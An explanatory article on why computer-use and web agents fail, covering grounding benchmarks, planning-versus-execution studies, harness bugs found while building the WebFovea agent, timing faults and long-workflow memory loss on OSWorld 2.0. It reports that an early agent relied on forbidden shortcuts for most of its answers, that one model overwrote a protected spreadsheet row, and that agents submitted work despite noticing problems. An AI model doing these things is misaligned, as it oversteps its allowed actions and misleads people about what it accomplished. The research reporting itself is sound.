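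On the desktop part of ScreenSpot, GPT-4V scored 20.2% on text targets and 11.8% on icons, according to Wizwand's *GUI Grounding on ScreenSpot Desktop V1*. SeeClick scored 72.2% and 30%, and UGround-V1-7B, a later model trained for grounding, scored 93.8% and 76.4%. Scores may have been lower on icons because icons are harder to describe, and perhaps also because they are badly described in the training data. Jitkajornwanich points out that agents learn from collections whose accessibility trees have the gaps described above, but doesn't test whether those gaps lower accuracy. By May 2026 the best overall score on ScreenSpot was 95.8%, by Qwen3 VL 32B, which left little room to show differences between models.

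*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses smaller targets. Its images are full high-resolution screens from professional software, where a toolbar icon fills a tiny part of the picture. The set has 1,581 instructions across 23 applications and three operating systems, according to LLM Stats' *ScreenSpot Pro Leaderboard*. The counts listed on the benchmark's own site add up to 977 text targets and 604 icons.

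Early grounding models did very badly on ScreenSpot-Pro. Wizwand's *GUI Grounding on ScreenSpot-Pro CAD* reports that in engineering programs such as AutoCAD, UGround-7B hit 14.2% of text targets and 1.6% of icons, or one of 64. In creative software such as Photoshop, CogAgent-18B hit 9.6% of text targets and no icons, according to Wizwand's *GUI Grounding on ScreenSpot-Pro Creative*.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 92.7% on the full benchmark without tools. As of early December, this appears to be the highest published score. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.9%, so missed targets fell from about 365 to about 115. The same table lists Claude Fable 5 at 87.3%, measured on Mythos, a version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI reports each model's best result at any level of reasoning effort, so an agent that runs at low effort to save time might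 be less accurate.

### What a one-click test leaves out

ScreenSpot-Pro covers only desktop programs and operating systems, with no web browser, so a score of 92.7% doesn't mean that an agent will pick the wrong element in one click out of fourteen on a website. Its targets are probably smaller than most buttons on a hotel site, which would make it harder than ordinary web use, but it doesn't test some of the things that make websites hard.

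The benchmark's biggest omission is the decision about what to click. Its instruction leads to one target on the screen, and the model only has to find it. The Lisbon agent has to work out from "refundable, under 150 euros a night, rated 8 or higher" that it now needs the second of three reserve buttons. If it clicks the exact centre of the first button, the booking is wrong even though the click was accurate. Hugging Face, which hosts and tests open models, separates these abilities in a collection of 13 benchmarks. It lists ScreenSpot-Pro under perception and grounding, and has separate groups for single actions and for multi-step tasks.

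In the test, the target is also already in the picture. On a real page it may be further down, hidden until the pointer hovers over something, or missing altogether, and the agent should then scroll, look elsewhere or give up on that route. The test also doesn't measure what happens after the click. On a live site, an agent that opens the wrong menu can close it and try again, so some wrong clicks only add a step, while others, as with the non-refundable room, cost money.

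In tests made from recorded demonstrations, the targets can also be better labelled than other elements on the same screens. Jitkajornwanich matched 26,205 actions to the elements that people had touched. On the screens visited, tappable graphics without text had descriptions 9.0 percentage points more often if people had touched them than if they had not. An agent that works from labels would therefore look slightly better on such recordings than on randomly chosen controls from the same apps. The difference is small, and it too comes from phone apps.

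### Planning and execution tested separately

One-click tests can't measure how much grounding matters in a whole task, but a study can give the agent a correct plan and see whether it still fails. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) did this in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, presented in July at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. They used the 104 test tasks of Mind2Web-Live, which run on live websites. One task is to find the GameStop nearest to a given zip code, get its opening hours and set it as the home store.

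In their agent, a model first plans a few subgoals, starting from the site's home page. The agent then carries out each subgoal through clicks, typing and other actions, while a judge model checks whether the subgoal has been met. If a subgoal keeps failing, the agent can replan once, either from the last point that worked or from scratch. The main model was gpt-5-nano, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for comparison. All three are small, cheap models, and they received the pages as text only.

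The plans were fairly good. Aghzal and colleagues compared them with reference plans based on key steps that experts had marked for each task. When gpt-5-nano planned in ordinary language, it left out only 4.2% of the reference steps, but 29.4% of the steps it wrote matched nothing in the reference. It did better in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a formal notation that states each action's preconditions and effects. The PDDL plans left out 2.2% of the reference steps, and 15.4% of the steps in them were unmatched. They also needed fewer actions, an average of 8.89 compared with 11.94 for the ordinary-language plans.

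When Aghzal and colleagues gave gpt-5-nano the correct reference plans, it completed every subgoal in 38.5% of the plans and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. It did only slightly worse with its own PDDL plans. The tasks were also short, with reference plans averaging about three subgoals and seven actions. Because the agent failed most tasks even with a correct plan, the researchers call execution the main bottleneck.

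The other two models did worse with the same plans:

| | gpt-5-nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed with reference plans | 36.4% | 29.2% | 17.3% |
| Actions that changed nothing on the page | 34.2% | 23.6% | 41.2% |
| Direct jumps to an address that led nowhere | 32.0% | 25.3% | 31.2% |
| Failures due to repeating one action | 10.4% | 16.7% | 6.7% |

These figures are somewhat uncertain because gpt-5-nano judged all the runs, including its own, and may have favoured its own. When Aghzal and colleagues checked 50 of its final verdicts by hand, they agreed with 43. An error of that size could move the success rates by several percentage points, but probably not enough to raise 36.4% to a good score.

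Aghzal and colleagues compared output formats and found that 34.0% of gpt-5-nano's actions were invalid when it had to write out the whole action, including the target element, compared with 2.0% when it chose from a numbered list of the actions available on the page. But an unsure model tended to pick an arbitrary number from the list. The list removed most of the errors that a harness can detect, but some of them probably became valid clicks on the wrong element. The researchers recommend letting the model signal that it is unsure instead of forcing a click at every step.

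The third format added broader actions, such as searching Google and opening a URL directly. The results with reference plans used this format. Only 3.0% of the agent's actions were invalid, so invented elements can't explain most of the failures. When the agent got stuck, it often searched Google or guessed a URL, and 16.7% of its actions took place outside the website it was meant to use.

Replanning helped substantially, even though the new plans were less like the reference. In PDDL, the share of missing steps rose from 2.2% to 14.5%, perhaps partly because the model was told to list only the remaining steps if it kept the old plan. Replanning also gives the agent a second try on a site it has already seen, so the gain doesn't show that the first plans were bad.

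### Does the finding hold for stronger models?

In this study, "execution" covers much more than picking an element. Some failures were wrong picks, as when the agent needed to filter by the Safety department and clicked a button labelled "Safety" that led to a page about the company's safety practices. In another run, on the Six Flags site, the agent found the park selector but failed three times to select the right park, so it seems to have had the right control and been unable to operate it. Aghzal and colleagues don't count how often the agent clicked a real but wrong element, and an action that changes nothing could be a wrong pick or a failed attempt to use the right element. So their numbers support the claim that execution was the bottleneck, but not the narrower claim that grounding was.

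The narrower claim looks doubtful for the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra finds tiny icons in professional software that the specialised models of 2025 missed. Han's work with Claude Opus 4.6 also suggests that many apparent misses come from the harness, and OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long computer tasks, does not identify clicking as the main problem. If the "Safety" button was in a menu and not among the filters, a model that reads screenshots would also have seen that.

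*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), a September benchmark of over 300 computer tasks split into more than 2,800 subgoals, still lists click errors among the failures of various models. Claude Opus 5, one of the best performers, scored 75.7%. Dong's summary doesn't separate the leading models' click errors from those of weaker ones, so it is unclear how many of the points Opus 5 lost were due to clicks.

The broader finding that agents fail more in carrying out a plan than in making one could well hold for better models, because part of the difficulty lies in the websites and the harness. But the tasks in the ACL study needed only about seven actions, and three subgoals are easy to plan. The Lisbon task has six conditions and two websites, so planning and memory would have more chances to fail. The direct way to test the finding on a current model would be to give it the same reference plans, with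 screenshots, and separate the failures where it picked the wrong element from those where it picked the right one but the action didn't work.

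## How a correct decision can still fail to take effect on the page

Suppose the Lisbon agent has correctly picked the button that reserves the refundable room at 139 euros. So far the model has only written a line of text. A fault in any of the harness's four stages (parsing, execution, feedback and observation) can still make the booking fail, and the record of the run will often make it look as though the model chose badly.

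Han worked through such faults while building WebFovea, an agent that came second in the WebRetriever Challenge 2026 with 57 points out of 100. In this contest, an agent starts at a given address on a live website and must use the site's own pages to find one checkable answer, such as a figure on a statistics portal. The organisers ran each entry on 100 hidden tasks and returned only the total score. Han used Claude Opus 4.6 for every entry. The model received screenshots and the text of its earlier thoughts and actions, and replied with pixel coordinates.

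Han started from a template that the organisers had written for UI-TARS 1.5 and given to every team, but used it with a different model. Some of the faults below come from that mismatch, and a product built around a single model may never have had them.

### Replies that the harness misreads

Opus sometimes wrote out the rest of a run in a single reply, including invented website responses and a final answer. In one case Han's harness submitted that answer at step 1, before the agent had seen any data. The harness now keeps only the first thought and action in each reply.

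The model also sometimes ended an action with a control marker, a string that language models use to signal the end of a turn. The harness typed the marker into the page as part of the text. On one data portal, where the agent was looking for the consumer price index for June 2022, the filter box included the marker in its search and found nothing. The model eventually identified the problem, but every reply went into the history it read at the next step, and it kept producing the marker until its 40 steps ran out.

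This happened in 15 of 305 local runs, or 4.9%. Only one of the 13 that Han could score succeeded, compared with 41.7% of the clean runs. The gap may overstate the harm, since hard tasks tend to need more steps, which give the marker more chances to appear. Han also replayed 7,705 recorded steps through a filter that strips such markers. The filter changed all 551 contaminated steps and none of the others, so it is safe, but the replay doesn't show how many more tasks would have succeeded with it.

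### Clicks that land three quarters of the way

The most damaging fault was in how coordinates were converted. The browser window was 1920 by 1080 pixels, yet none of the 1,312 clicks in Han's first full run landed to the right of pixel 1440 or below pixel 810. A test image with six markers at known positions showed that the service running the model was shrinking each screenshot to about 1440 by 810 before the model received it. The model gave positions in the smaller image, and the harness used them as positions in the full window.

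On the film database IMDb, for example, the model aimed at a "Movie" button that it saw at (284, 396). The correct conversion is

$$x = 284 \times \frac{1920}{1440} \approx 379, \qquad y = 396 \times \frac{1080}{810} = 528.$$

A harness that clicks at the coordinates (284, 396) without converting them to the window's scale misses the target by about 163 pixels. With this fault, the click always misses by a quarter of the target's distance from the top left corner of the window. A large menu button in that corner would still work, but a click meant for a "Reserve" button near the bottom right would land more than 500 pixels away. The harness could not reach about 44% of the window. Anyone reading the log would probably conclude that the model was bad at finding buttons, although it had been accurate to within a few pixels.

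Han fixed this by shrinking the screenshots in the harness and converting with the measured ratio. In a paired test on 24 tasks, the old version solved 8 and the fixed version solved those 8 plus 12 more, which would be very unlikely if the two versions were equally good. The share of runs that hit the step limit fell from 67% to 4%.

The newer version contained other changes, so the test doesn't isolate the conversion's effect. Han attributes most of the gain to the conversion because misplaced clicks had kept the agent looping until it reached the limit. The old version could jump straight to any web address, which raised its score, so the true gain may be larger.

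### Actions that fail without an error

A click in the right place can still do nothing useful. Han found several kinds of silent failure, most of which would be familiar to anyone who has written scripts to test websites.

Native dropdowns are one place where a correct click can seem to fail. When an agent clicks a plain HTML menu, such as one for the number of guests, the browser draws the list of options outside the page. The list never appears in the screenshot, so the agent sees no change. In one task, the agent clicked the same menu nine times and gave up. Han added a `select` action that sets the option directly and tolerates small differences in spelling, such as "Vietnam" for "Viet Nam".

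Typing fails in a similar way. The browser sends keystrokes to whichever element has the focus. If the agent clicks slightly beside the destination box and then types "Lisbon", the text ends up in another box or nowhere. In 15 of Han's 70 development tasks, the agent entered the same text more than once. A new `fill` action finds the text box at the given point, clears it, types into it and reads back its contents. Together with a fix for the Enter key, it raised successes on ten tasks from two to four. But the number of repeated entries, which Han had chosen beforehand as the measure of success, stayed at six. The agent used 12% fewer steps, so the change probably helped in a way Han had not expected.

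The template mistakenly instructed the model to submit text by ending it with a line break, even though the code never pressed Enter. Of 356 typing actions, 79 ended with a line break, and each time the text was not submitted and the expected results page did not load.

Clicks inside embedded frames can fail to register. In a scripted test without any model, Han sent three ordinary mouse clicks to a frame near the bottom of the window that was loaded from another site, and nothing happened. One click sent through the DOM to the element inside the frame worked. The final harness tries an ordinary click first, then clicks through the DOM if neither the page nor the frame changes. With this fallback, the agent selected Bolivia in an embedded list on a Tableau dashboard and read a value from the tooltip, solving a task it had failed in all earlier runs. This is only one task, but embedded charts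 of this kind are common on statistics sites.

### Telling the model what happened

A harness can execute an action correctly and still report the result wrongly. Han's harness records a fingerprint of the page before and after each action: its address, title, number of elements, length of text, scroll position and focus. If the two fingerprints match, the harness sends the model a note that nothing changed, with the name of the element under the click. A ticking clock or a rotating banner would make every click look successful if the harness used the simpler method of comparing screenshots.

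The first version of the fingerprint covered only the main page, so when a click inside a frame worked, the harness reported "no detectable change" and the model abandoned an action that had succeeded. Han extended the fingerprint to the frame. Any click on a frame moves the focus into it, so the harness now ignores that movement to avoid counting every such click as a success. A tooltip can also replace one value with another of the same length, such as 6.7 with 8.1, which leaves the length of the page's text unchanged. For hovering and for drawn charts, the harness therefore compares the text itself.

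Better feedback did little to help. Han took ten tasks in which the agent had been looping and added notes saying that nothing had changed. The agent still solved none of them and took 400 steps in total, the same as before. The model acknowledged the notes in its reasoning, then repeated the action. Yang and colleagues' harness also describes the effect of each action in words, and Han's result suggests that such messages may not be enough on their own, at least with this model.

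Stopping the agent automatically didn't work either. A rule that ended a run after six steps without change rescued no tasks and cut off one that would have succeeded. Han settled on limits for particular actions, such as two page reloads and fifteen uses of the back button per task. The harness blocks further attempts with a message giving the reason. There is little measured evidence for these limits. The reload limit was used in five tasks. It recovered two that were stuck on loading pages and saved steps in two others.

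The most and least effective of the added tools both worked at the last stage, preparing the next observation. When the model could hover over charts, it solved four of five tasks whose answers appeared only in tooltips, though the version tested also had the coordinate fix. A tool for checking a value against the page's text fixed none of the six tasks on which Han tried it. The model used it to look up short, ambiguous labels, one of which matched 124 elements.

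### Pages that change before the click arrives

Live pages also keep changing while the model generates its reply. If a banner loads above the hotel's rates and pushes them down the page, a click aimed at the 139-euro room may land on the 119-euro one. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a study of how attackers could exploit this delay, points out that browsers give an agent no standard way to freeze a page while it decides.

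Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, separate four ways in which timing can ruin a sensible action:

- The agent misses a change, such as a notification that disappears before the next screenshot.
- It acts on an old screenshot although a newer one is available.
- The action is right when the agent commits to it, but the page changes before the browser receives it.
- The action arrives after the opportunity has closed.

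Two of their runs show why response time alone can't identify the problem. Both took 400 milliseconds from screenshot to click, and both missed a notification. In one run, the notification disappeared after the agent had decided to click, so delivering the click faster would have helped. In the other, it had disappeared before the agent decided, but the agent's latest screenshot still showed it, so the agent needed a more recent screenshot.

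To test whether changing screens were confusing the agent, Chen and Wang showed it the same sequence of changing screens under two conditions. It succeeded in 96% of runs when its answer stayed valid however long it took, but in 29% when the task moved on while it was responding. In another test, the agent had to click a moving balloon. It always missed when it aimed at the balloon's original position. Correcting the position just before the click made it succeed every time, although the model's response time did not change. The same kind of correction raised the success rate of a smaller model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, from 0% to 69%.

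All five tasks were designed so that a late or outdated action fails, and ordinary pages, such as a hotel's, seldom have moving targets like the balloons. The results therefore show that the fault is real and often easy to fix, but not how much it lowers agents' success rates on ordinary websites. An agent that picks elements by number has some protection, because the harness can look up the element's current position when it clicks. This doesn't work if the site has rebuilt the list and the old element no longer exists.

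A more ordinary timing problem occurs at the end of the step, when the harness captures the next view too early. For example, an agent looking for hotels in Lisbon may click "Search", receive a half-loaded page and conclude that there are none. A fixed pause wastes time on fast pages and is too short for slow ones. Waiting for a full page load fails on sites that update only part of the page, because those updates don't trigger one. *WEBSERV* (2025), an environment for training web agents, waits until the page has had no outstanding network requests for a set period, such as half a second. Some pages never stop making requests, so WEBSERV returns an explicit error after a time limit. Han's harness waits one to eight seconds after opening a page, continuing as soon as the page settles.

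How much added pauses help depends on how the agent worked without them. Pasupuleti and colleagues had a model write whole test scripts in advance, and the scripts often clicked a button and checked the result immediately. Adding pauses cut timing failures from 25% to 5%, though some of the waiting was unnecessary. An agent that looks at the page after every action would probably gain less, because it already pauses while the model generates its reply.

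Sometimes the page never finishes loading. *WAREX* (2025) adds faults like this to existing benchmarks, including slow connections, error pages and pages whose buttons don't work. A person would usually refresh the page, and *WAREX* tests whether agents do the same.

### What the contest score measures

Han's four official entries, all from 2026, scored as follows:

| Date | Score | Main additions |
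|---|---|---|
| 29 August | 31 | Coordinate fix, `select`, hovering, ban on shortcuts |
| 31 August | 41 | Text search, back button, better sharing of tasks between browsers |
| 1 September | 46 | Marker filter, `fill`, working Enter key |
| 2 September | 57 | Clicks inside frames, limit of 80 steps, retries of failed model calls |

The first entry already included the coordinate fix, so the rise from 31 to 57 doesn't include its effect. Han never entered the original template, but it solved none of ten tasks in a local test with the same model. The total improvement from the template to the final agent is therefore probably greater than 26 points.

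However, not all of the rise came from actions that finally reached the page. The first entry ran out of time after 79 of the 100 tasks, and the second finished 97. Han estimates that about seven of the ten points gained between them came from finishing more tasks. The last entry allowed 80 steps per task. In a local test on eight tasks, raising the limit from 40 steps to 80 increased the number solved from at most one to four.

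Each score also comes from a single run on live sites. If the tasks are treated as independent, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 7 points. A rise of 26 points is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the rise from 41 to 46 could easily be. The tests of individual fixes used between 1 and 24 tasks and often bundled several changes, so they indicate the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. All the tests used one model, Opus 4.6. Han expects the four stages to apply to other models, but the coordinate fix and the marker filter address quirks of Opus 4.6 and the service that ran it.

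Before the contest, Han had also found that a decent score can hide a broken interface. An early version of the agent could open any address directly, and did so 692 times over 70 tasks. It also queried the sites' data interfaces in 18 tasks and visited search engines in 21. Such shortcuts, which the contest forbade, produced 58% of its correct answers. Han removed these actions from the harness, and the organisers deducted no points when they manually reviewed the final entry. A user who wants a published statistic may not care how the agent found it, but these shortcuts don't show that the agent can operate a page, which it would have to do to book the room in Lisbon.

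### The same model in different harnesses

Other studies have held the model fixed and changed the harness, the code around it. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists WebArena results for GPT-4o, an older model, that range from 19.2% to 54.6% depending on the harness.

Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026), in *WebPageBench*, tested newer models in September on 152 tasks across six mock websites, including a hotel search. The sites log events such as "room selected", and a program checks the log, so no judge model is involved. These are the percentages of tasks completed in four of the harnesses:

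| Model | OpenManus | browser-use | OpenHands | Ouroboros, fresh memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.2 | 71.1 | 57.2 | not listed |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.2 | 70.4 | 62.5 | 79.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 71.1 | 78.9 | 45.4 | not listed |

OpenManus was the best harness for Gemini and the worst for GPT-5.6 Luna, so a harness ranking based on one model can mislead users of another. Part of the variation in scores comes from differences in input, because OpenHands supplies only text and the others usually add a screenshot. Input type can't explain the 33.5-point difference in the DeepSeek row, because all three harnesses supplied only text there.

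Some of these gaps also have causes other than failed clicks. OpenManus uses browser-use to carry out its actions, so the differences of 8 to 11 points between those two columns must come mostly from prompts and planning, or from chance. Emelyanov and colleagues ran each pair only once, on Russian-language copies of websites that had no blocks or real payments.

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks, such as ordering food, on 144 live websites, and blocked the final request so that nobody was charged. All eight used a harness called OpenClaw. The project later ran some of the same models with another harness, Hermes, and published the results in tiger-ai-lab's *ClawBench* repository. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 33.3% with OpenClaw to 56.9% with Hermes, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 18.3% to 30.1%, and GPT-5.4's from 6.5% to 25.5%.

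The runs took place at different times, and the sites may have changed in between. Still, all three models gained at least 11 points. GPT-5.4's first result looks odd because its median run in OpenClaw had four browser actions and no outgoing web requests, so many of its runs probably never reached a website. Zhang and colleagues warn that a different harness might give different outcomes.

NAIL-Group's *ClawBench* dataset card from May 2026 reports an even starker case on a newer set of 130 tasks. GLM-5.1 reached the correct final request in 48.5% of them with Hermes and in none with OpenClaw. The card gives no cause, but a result of exactly zero suggests that something in the setup failed outright, which would be a less interesting kind of harness effect. HarnessBench, a sister project, is meant to compare six harnesses on the original 153 tasks with one fixed model, but in June 2026 its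 results table still held only placeholders.

Switching harness often has a much smaller effect outside web browsing. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), where agents organise scattered information, it moved the average score by less than one point, about as much as rerunning the same system. For coding agents, the effect falls somewhere in between. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites earlier comparisons with gaps of 4.9 to 27.4 points, but most of them lacked repeated runs to show how much of the gap was noise. Its own tests found real effects for particular pairs of model and harness, but the direction of those effects depended on the model. One plausible reason for the larger gaps on the web is that a coding agent works with text and usually gets an error message when a command fails, while a web agent often has to infer the outcome from a picture.

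Evidence is mixed on whether better models depend less on the harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which is unrelated to HarnessBench, ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general tasks. Stronger models varied less between harnesses when the pass mark was 0.8 out of 1 (a rank correlation of −0.73), but not when only full marks counted (+0.16). The stricter measure seems more relevant to web agents, because a booking with one wrong date is no use to the traveller.

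A model can also come to depend on the harness it was trained in. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) describes a web agent that received each page as a list of labelled fields. Reversing the order of the fields without changing their content cut its success rate from 85.0% to 19.2%. A developer who repairs the harness of a specially trained agent may therefore have to retrain the model before the repair helps.

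## How agents lose track of a long task

Even when an agent chooses the right elements and the harness carries out every action, the run can fail because the agent no longer has the facts it needs. In the Lisbon task, the refund terms determine which button to click at step 22 but may have appeared on the screen only at step 9, so the agent has to keep them somewhere for the steps in between.

### Four places to keep the task state

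Agents lose track of a long task most directly through the model's context, the text and images the model receives at each step. The model retains nothing from earlier steps unless the harness sends it again. At the average length of NEC's accessibility trees, a million-token context window fills up after about 148 pages, and cost becomes a problem long before that. Harnesses therefore drop old pages, and the one used by He and colleagues kept only the last three. Once a page is dropped, the agent has only what it wrote about that page at the time.

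Models have become much better at finding things that are still in the context. In OpenAI's MRCR test, the model must retrieve one of eight similar items from a very long conversation. With 512,000 to a million tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the test question specifies what to look for, while an agent about to click "Reserve" has to think of checking refunds on its own.

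Text summaries are the second place where details get lost. When the context fills up, many harnesses have the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary, a step called compaction. The summary keeps only what seemed important when the model wrote it. In a programming example from OpenAI, a summary can leave out why an earlier fix failed. In a long run, each new summary condenses the previous one, so a detail must be included every time to remain available.

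An agent can also write notes outside its context, in a file or, for the Lisbon task, in the spreadsheet. Their wording stays the same however many times the context is summarized. Notes help only if the agent records the right facts and rereads them. They can also go out of date, and a note such as "139 euros, 2 rooms left" may be wrong ten minutes later.

The website holds part of the task state. The search form contains the dates, the filters contain the price limit, and the shopping cart contains the items chosen so far, so the agent can check these instead of remembering them. But a site may clear the filters after a new search, and it keeps the results of old decisions after the user has changed the request.

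*EGOUSEBENCH* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested such changes in November on imitations of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps. The requests concerned things a user was looking at through a wearable camera. On 98 tasks, the user changed the request either while the agent was working or after it had finished. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 73.5% of tasks when the change came during the work and 53.1% when it came afterwards. In most of the tasks that accounted for this gap, the agent found a valid new item but left the old one selected. GPT-6.1 Terra, a stronger model, dropped from 89.8% to 81.6%.

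### How "refundable" drops out of the Lisbon task

Suppose the harness keeps three screenshots, and the model summarises older steps from time to time. The run might go like this:

| Step | What happens | What the agent still has about refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The agent opens Hotel Alfama's page, which offers a double at 119 euros without refunds and at 139 euros with free cancellation | Both rates, on the screen |
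| 10 | It writes "Alfama looks good, from 119 euros, rated 8.6" and goes on to the next hotel | Both rates, in a recent screenshot |
| 13 | The harness drops the screenshot of Alfama's rates | Nothing about which rate is refundable |
| 18 | The agent writes "Five hotels checked. Alfama meets the conditions and is cheapest" | A false impression that the 119-euro rate qualifies |
| 22 | It returns to Alfama and reserves the room at 119 euros | The word "refundable" in the user's request |

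The user's request stayed in the context throughout, but the agent lost the fact that only the 139-euro rate satisfied it. The summary at step 18 replaced that fact with a wrong conclusion. The page at step 22 shows both rates again, so the agent could still catch the mistake by reading them, but it has little reason to because its summary already contains a conclusion.

In this run, the agent clicks the button it intended to click, but the resulting booking is the same as if it had clicked the wrong row by accident.

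### Long workflows in OSWorld 2.0

The most detailed evidence on long tasks comes from *OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark that Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab released in June 2026. Its 108 workflows use desktop programs and 31 self-hosted web services, such as email, a bank and a team chat. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls (single actions such as a click or a keystroke) per workflow, compared with about 30 steps per task in the original OSWorld.

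In one workflow, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads a PDF guide to an old reimbursement portal, finds the right amounts in messy receipts, and matches them to emails and bank charges. The portal requires employee details that appear only in a previous report. Partway through, a new email arrives that changes what the agent should claim. The agent can resolve one inconsistency in the evidence only by asking the user, who is simulated by a language model.

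A grader checks the final state against an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. Epoch AI, a research group that also publishes the results, describes two scores. Full completion is the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints that pass. If the Lisbon task had ten equally weighted checkpoints and the agent failed only the one for refund terms, it would get a partial score of 90% and no credit for full completion.

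These are some of the June results, with a budget of 500 steps. "Batched" means the model could send several actions in one step.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, single actions | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | $76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | $34 |
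| Claude Opus 4.7, single actions | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | $36 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95 | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, single actions | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 | $22 |
| Kimi 2.6, single actions | 4.6% | 22.1% | 179 | $7 |

On the short tasks of OSWorld-Verified, a version of the original benchmark, Opus 4.8 scored 83.5%. Within OSWorld 2.0, completion rates also fell as workflows got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed 20–24% of the workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models compared completed more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, or any that take longer.

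Longer workflows are probably also harder in other ways, so these figures don't measure forgetting alone. Even among workflows that take a person less than half an hour, 44.4% were hard for the agents, which averaged a partial score below 30% on them. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to demands such as closing a pop-up that keeps moving or checking by eye whether a video edit worked.

Giving the agents more steps or more thinking had uneven effects. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of tasks whether its budget was 150, 300 or 500 steps, probably because it used only about 95 on average. Snorkel AI, a data company and partner in the benchmark, publishes a leaderboard on its *OSWorld 2.0* page. There, Sonnet 4.6's partial score rose from 33.9% at medium effort to 41.5% at maximum effort, but its full completion rate fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task.

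The benchmark is a poor guide to live websites because its web services are self-hosted. Many of its workflows also test skills that a web agent seldom needs, and 30 of the 108 involve editing images, audio, video or 3D models. An agent that completes a fifth of these workflows might do much better or worse on a long task that uses only web pages.

### What went wrong in the long runs

Yuan and colleagues reviewed the runs and found that agents dropped requirements explicitly stated in the instructions, such as a file format or a naming rule. Basic clicking and coding were seldom the problem. In the expense claim, Opus 4.7 kept track of most of the evidence across a long series of screens, but the daily allowances and attachments had become inexact by the time it submitted the report. The researchers attribute such losses to agents keeping early findings only in their compressed reasoning.

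In one purchase-order workflow, information goes stale while the agent is working. As the agent reads a request, a chat message arrives that overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted vendors. Agents tended to stick to the plan they had already made. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet's structure intact but missed one colleague's approval. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row.

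In other runs the agent didn't have the information it needed and went ahead anyway. One workflow is an application for a US visa document that requires evidence of the applicant's finances. The weaker agents submitted an incomplete form, although they could have asked the simulated user for what was missing.

To find out which difficulties caused failures, the researchers checked whether each agent had reached a given difficulty and whether it had failed because of it. An agent that gets stuck on the first screen, for instance, never reaches a later change of plan, so that run can't show how it would handle one. Agents did worst when they had to infer facts that the instructions left out, keep track of many items, reconcile conflicting sources or respond to changes partway through. All four require the agent to maintain accurate information about something the current screen doesn't show.

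Agents also did little to correct their mistakes. The researchers divided the runs into stretches of five steps and labelled each by its main activity. Recovering from errors and repairing earlier work took up less than 7% of the budget for every model, and checking results took up about 10% overall. Agents often noticed a problem but submitted the work anyway.

Yuan and colleagues expect large gains from more monitoring and self-repair. That seems plausible, but the 7% figure is weak evidence for it, since an agent that made no mistakes would have nothing to repair. MiniMax M3 devoted the largest share to recovery and repair but fully completed only 4.6% of the tasks. The labels also come from a single run per model, so they describe how these agents behaved but don't show what would have prevented the failures.

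### Later scores on OSWorld 2.0

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0. The corresponding figure for Opus 4.8 is its partial score of 54.8%, not its 20.6%. Even this comparison is loose, because OpenAI used the benchmark's August release and only the tasks that work without internet access. On the same subset, OpenAI lists 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5, 2.4 points below Astra.

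Several other results have appeared since June. Steel, which tracks published scores, lists many of them with notes on how each vendor ran the test.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Who ran it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | second entry on Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
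| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, August release |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | entry on Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular, a partner in the benchmark |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not given | 69.2% | Google, offline subset, best of three runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, offline subset |

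Snorkel AI doesn't explain why Opus 5 appears twice at maximum effort with such different scores. According to Steel, the August release changed both the tasks and the grading, so the two entries may come from different releases. If so, changes in the test could explain part of the apparent progress since June.

The table also allows a rough estimate of how many tasks GPT-6 Astra completes in full. Simular Sai, whose partial score is nearly the same as Astra's, completed 28.3%, and Muse Spark 1.3, whose partial score is slightly lower, completed 39.3%. Astra's rate could plausibly be in that range or a little outside it. In early December the leaderboard had no entry for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the current best is unknown. The full-completion rate has clearly risen since June, but none of these results reaches half of the workflows.

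### Finding the step where a run goes wrong

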